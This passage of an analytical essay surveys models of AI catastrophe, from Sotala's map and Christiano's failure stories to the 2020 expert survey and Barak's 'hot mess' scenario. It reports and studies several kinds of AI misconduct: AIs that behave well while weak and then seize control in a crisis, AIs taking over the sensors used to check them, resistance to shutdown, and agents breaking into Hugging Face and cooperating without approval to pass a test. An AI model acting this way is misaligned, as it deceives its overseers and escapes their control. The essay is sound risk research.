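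Another reader doubted that an AI could improve itself explosively without better hardware, and thought a cap on computing power would be an easier safeguard. Sotala replied that the top chess program of 2014 could beat a top program of 2006 with only 2% of the computing power, so better software had made chess programs at least 50 times as efficient in eight years. The example shows that a cap on hardware would leave room for improvement, but people made those gains over years, so it doesn't show how quickly an AI could improve itself.

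The reader who complained that Sotala had left out human defenders also rejected the purpose of the map. This reader found even "friendly" AI terrifying, and asked for a definition of AI risk that did not depend on human morality. Sotala had no rigorous one. He thought some futures would be horrifying and others fantastic, and that AIs would probably need some grounding in human values to avoid the horrifying ones. He also thought that people construct their moralities and keep changing them. His 2018 definition of catastrophe, ten million deaths, avoids most of this difficulty, but the value claim still refers to a conflict with human values.

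On LessWrong, Sotala's 2018 summary of the chapter received a score of 45 and four comments, one of them his own. Gordon Seidoh Worley welcomed the concrete examples, especially of slow disasters that people might not notice until too late, because the examples might help someone living through one recognize it. A few years later, another reader realized that work on pandemics or nuclear weapons could also reduce the danger from AI, since a hostile AI might use these as tools. The reader was unsure how much more valuable this made such work, but it is a practical lesson from the map, because it means people can weaken some of the routes without changing the AI.

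A third reader asked whether Sotala wanted to persuade critics or recommend safeguards, and he answered "both". The reader then supposed that AIs with only a major advantage made up a tenth of the danger, and asked whether any measures would be worth a tenth of all safety resources. Sotala assumed that such measures existed but could not say what they might be.

### Later use of the map

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* is the clearest early academic use of the map. It cites Sotala's work from 2016 and 2017, including his scenarios in which an AI gains a decisive advantage without improving itself. It sorts several dozen scenarios of its own by how powerful the AI is and by who or what is responsible. These include a wrong command given to an army of robots, an AI that causes a disaster in order to escape, and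 a cold war between two AIs that share control of the world.

Turchin and Denkenberger define catastrophe more narrowly than Sotala, counting only human extinction or the end of civilization. They conclude, as one of Sotala's readers had in 2016, that no single strategy would prevent every scenario. They add that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work on narrow AI, which depends mainly on the people who use it. One of their examples is a computer virus that reads someone's email, writes convincing messages in the same style and spreads to cars, drones and home robots.

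The researchers leave the probability of each scenario to later work, but argue that the large number of scenarios suggests there are more to come. The number is weak evidence of danger, since it depends on how finely they divide the possibilities. Their list includes an attack by alien AI, and they consider some of its other entries improbable.

Sotala used the chapter in a later online debate about AIs that outcompete people economically. He added two points that bear on Barnett's hope that AIs will respect our legal system: powerful AIs that obeyed the law might still be able to change it, and people often agree to legal deals that harm them. The person he was answering agreed with nearly everything, but noticed that the chapter does not quite explain what happens to people once AIs have outcompeted them. Sotala describes in detail how AIs could gain power, but he says much less about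 how power gained by the gradual route would lead to ten million deaths.

In June 2024 a Polish engineering trade journal published a translation of the whole chapter. In January the same journal had published a translation of Omohundro (2024), who argues that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care. The translation brought Sotala's map to readers who would probably never have seen the original, but some of it was out of date, including the claim that AI researchers did not use confinement because their systems were nowhere near general intelligence.

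Sotala's *Academic Papers* lists the chapter as peer-reviewed, but its influence is hard to judge from citation counts. Rankless' *Kaj Sotala*, which uses OpenAlex data, lists 154 citations across nine of his papers but gives no separate figure for the chapter. Citation counts also miss most of the blog posts in which people have debated AI scenarios. The EA Forum's entry on the two kinds of risk model uses Carlsmith as its example of a chain and Soares as its example of a list, although Soares wrote four years after Sotala. The map's influence seems to have been modest, with one clear exception.

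### Slower disasters

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, did much more to shape later discussion. It described two disasters that could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability.

In the first scenario, people train AIs to meet targets that are easy to measure. For example, a police system learns to reduce *reported* crime, which it can do by preventing crime or by discouraging reports. People lose control gradually as such systems take over law enforcement, companies and factories, and the systems' targets replace what people want.

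In the second scenario, training accidentally produces AIs that seek influence. They behave well while they are weak, because people shut down disobedient systems. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes some automated systems fail, the failures spread, and the AIs take over while people are too disorganized to stop them.

There is no sign that Christiano drew on Sotala, although his first disaster resembles Sotala's gradual shift in power. But Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin, who compared seven takeover scenarios in 2021, said that similar work by Sotala had partly inspired them. Three of the scenarios are Christiano's, two are by the researcher Andrew Critch, and one is by Kokotajlo. The seventh is the classic story, which they call "brain in a box". The final column of the table gives the closest match on Sotala's map.

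| Scenario | Speed | AIs in control | What happens | Closest route on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | An AI suddenly becomes superintelligent and takes over | Individual takeoff |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | AIs divide up industry and use up resources that people need to live | Collective takeoff |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Slow | Many | AIs pursue poor targets and people lose influence | Gradual shift in power |
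| Another failure story | Slow | Many | AIs learn to make things look good, then seize the sensors people use to check on them | Gradual shift in power |
| Production web | Slow | Many | AIs run companies to maximize output, whatever the cost to people | Gradual shift in power |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Slow | Many | AIs that want influence take over during a crisis | Gradual shift in power |
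| Soft takeoff | Slow | One | One project slowly pulls ahead of all its rivals | Individual takeoff |

Sotala's map has a place for all seven, but it would put four of them in the same place because they differ mainly in how the AIs came to have the wrong goals and in how people respond. Sotala left the question of how AIs come to have the wrong goals to others. Clarke and Martin made it one of their three main distinctions, along with speed and the number of AIs.

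In a second post, Clarke and Martin examined the assumptions about human behavior behind each story. In the fast stories, people have no time to react. In the slow stories, companies and governments keep using dangerous systems for years, sometimes after serious accidents, which requires very strong competition or unclear warnings. The slow stories therefore avoid the doubtful assumption of a sudden takeoff but depend on a doubtful assumption about how people would behave.

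They illustrated the uncertainty with two precedents. Countries have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so people might also hold back from using AIs that had proved dangerous. But people might instead respond as slowly as they have to climate change, a comparison Carlsmith made, because the benefits of AI would be immediate and the damage could come later. The response might depend on how soon and how visibly AI does harm.

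They also thought a story becomes less plausible if it requires many human decisions to all go wrong, which is the chain objection applied to the slow scenarios. They referred readers to Sotala's chapter for a detailed discussion of one such decision, whether to release an AI.

Clarke and Martin also used Sotala's idea of a major strategic advantage. Hitler had almost no money or power in 1920, but 20 years later he could cause far more than ten million deaths. They took this as a reason to think an AI might not need a large share of the world's resources to become dangerous. The example may reassure critics of the classic story more than it should, but it is also a special case. Hitler gained control of a powerful state with the help of millions of supporters, and very few people with similar ambitions have succeeded.

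Clarke and Martin also invented new scenarios by changing one or more features of these stories. In one, an AI takes over with a single ability, such as extraordinary skill at manipulation or hacking, to which society happens to be vulnerable. This closely resembles Sotala's idea of crucial capabilities, so a table of features can lead different people to the same neglected possibility.

### The survey of 2020

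Earlier surveys asked experts to estimate the overall risk. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes one from 2012 to 2014, in which people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and technical researchers put it at around 7%. The survey could not show what kind of catastrophe either group had in mind.

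Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked that question. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, most of them at leading organizations in the field, and 75 replied (56%). The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of these had been the cause:

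- A single hostile AI quickly became able to dominate the world. The survey called this "Superintelligence".
- Many AIs that sought influence turned on people, as in part 2 of Christiano's post.
- AIs pursued goals that were easy to measure, as in part 1.
- People fought a war that would not have become a catastrophe without advances in AI.
- Someone deliberately misused AI, outside such a war.
- Something else happened.

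The survey used the five scenarios that were most prominent at the time, none of which came from Sotala. The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The median respondent gave the first three, in which AIs take control, a combined 50%. So even among specialists in AI risk, the typical respondent thought half of the danger might lie outside AI takeover.

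These researchers gave "other" 20%, more than any named scenario, whereas the students and mechanics in the fault-tree experiments gave too little weight to causes that were not on the list. But some of the scenarios the researchers had in mind were variations on the named ones, so part of that 20% should be counted under those.

The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed widely. For the "Superintelligence" scenario, a quarter of the answers were 5% or lower and a quarter were 20% or higher. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (a random answer) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

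Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario, which also fits the complaint that discussion had concentrated on one story. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warn that respondents may have done so only because they came to think some other disaster would happen first, not because they found the scenario's premises less convincing.

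### What a spread of answers can show

In the survey, the experts' average probability is spread over many scenarios. This doesn't by itself show that AI risk is disjunctive, because the average could be spread out even if each expert considered only one scenario likely and they disagreed about which one.

Suppose two groups of six experts consider the same six scenarios. In the first group, every expert gives each scenario an equal chance. In the second, each expert is certain of a different scenario. Both groups have the same average for each scenario, so you can tell them apart only by how far individual answers fall from the average.

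| Group | Average for each scenario | Typical distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone spreads their answers evenly | 17% | 0 points |
| Everyone is certain of a different scenario | 17% | 28 points |
| The 2020 respondents | 15% to 25% | 9 to 18 points |

The real respondents were between the two extremes. Most did not think all the scenarios were about equally likely, since 64% gave at least three of them a chance of 10% or less. If a respondent in that group gave answers that added up to 100%, the remaining three scenarios had at least 70% between them.

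Suppose six experts each put the overall risk at 30%, and a critic shows that one of the six scenarios is impossible. If each expert had spread the risk evenly across the scenarios, every estimate falls to 25%. If each had put all of it on a different scenario, one estimate falls to zero and the other five do not change. The average is 25% in both cases, but in the second, at most one expert can be right, and their disagreement is a reason to doubt that they know the overall risk.

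An outsider who trusts all six equally should still take several scenarios seriously. The spread of their views can therefore be a good guide to what to prepare for, even if it is poor evidence that many routes are likely.

The survey also could not show how large the risk is, because respondents had to assume that a catastrophe had happened. Respondents who disagreed about the overall risk could therefore have given identical answers. For example, a scenario with a 16% share has a 0.16% chance of happening if the overall risk is 1%, and an 8% chance if it is 50%.

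Some of the wording was unclear too. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's definition of a catastrophe caused by AI included any that better decisions about AI would have prevented, such as a nuclear war that a safe AGI could have stopped if people had built one in time. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. The scenarios could also overlap, and the three researchers advised readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

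The researchers answered the survey more than two years before ChatGPT appeared and almost six years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The survey's main finding, that specialists disagreed widely about which scenario to fear, may have held up better than its percentages.

### Newer surveys

More recent surveys show more about how worried experts are than about what they expect to happen. AI Impacts' wiki page *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, last revised in July 2024, reports that the median machine learning researcher in the group's large survey put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5% to 10%, depending on the question.

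The same page divides the danger into four scenarios: hostile AIs take control, AI strengthens people with destructive aims, people use AI in ways that cause accidents, or AI makes competition more destructive. AI Impacts found the argument for the first scenario the most suggestive, "though not watertight", and thought the arguments about bad actors raised the risk only moderately. It did not report how the surveyed researchers would divide their 5% to 10% among the four. Among the general arguments against worrying, it listed a shortage of concrete scenarios that seem plausible and realistic, although Sotala's readers had praised him for supplying some six years earlier.

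*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), whose title uses slang for the probability of an AI disaster, reported that researchers still lacked data on which arguments and scenarios experts found most plausible. Its survey found that many AI experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned.

That could mean the arguments persuade people who study them, or that the people who study them were already worried. Either way, it is a reason to be careful with the 2020 survey, which went only to specialists in AI safety and governance. They had thought about the scenarios more than most people, but they had also chosen careers that make sense mainly if the danger is real.

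### Barak's "hot mess"

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, took up the question in July 2026 in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He supposes that AI has turned out very badly for the United States or for humanity, and looks for the cause. His five families of scenarios, which he stresses can overlap, are misuse, misaligned AI, a few people seizing power, a global shift toward authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" with no single cause. He does not mention Sotala.

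Two of the families on Barak's list are about political power. Neither requires a hostile AI, so Sotala's map would not include them, and neither has to involve deaths. Barak's list is broader partly because he counts more outcomes as bad.

He considers some familiar dangers less likely than others do. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, since it can fix faulty code and monitor networks whose owners cannot afford security staff. He is less sure about biological weapons. He finds the gradual story in *AI 2027* much more realistic than the sudden takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but doubts both. He thinks current AIs go wrong in ways related to their task, such as cheating on it, and do not secretly pursue unrelated goals. If so, people can use AIs to monitor other AIs without worrying that they will conspire.

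The July break-in at Hugging Face supports the first part of this view, since the agents were trying to pass a test. It is less reassuring about the second part, because the agents cooperated without approval. But they were not acting as monitors, so the incident does not show that an AI told to watch for misbehavior would join in.

If things do go badly, Barak's best guess is the hot mess. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and public opposition slows the building of data centers. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the government restricts new models to laboratories and the military. China starts a secret program, each side fears the other, and one strikes first while it thinks it has the advantage. Barak compares this with the First World War, which no country involved had intended to become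 a four-year global conflict.

This resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis but differs from the view of Turchin and Denkenberger, who think that most accidents have one main cause and that prevention should focus on it.

A hot mess does not fit a simple list of routes either, because none of the harms has to be catastrophic by itself. If five lesser harms each had an independent 50% chance, and any four together were enough to cause a collapse, the chance of collapse would be 19%. That is about the same as with five independent routes that each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe alone. But preventing one of the lesser harms would cut the risk to 6%, while blocking one of the five routes would cut it only to 15%.

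The harms would probably not be independent. In Barak's example, each harm makes the next more likely, which would raise the risk but also make stopping an early one more valuable.

Barak shares the worry that keeping the best models in a few hands would make misuse harder but a seizure of power easier, and he prefers wide access with close monitoring. This view suits his employer, which sells access to AI, though his argument for it is about democracy. He supports AI safety research either way, because he thinks it would help in nearly every scenario, including the hot mess.
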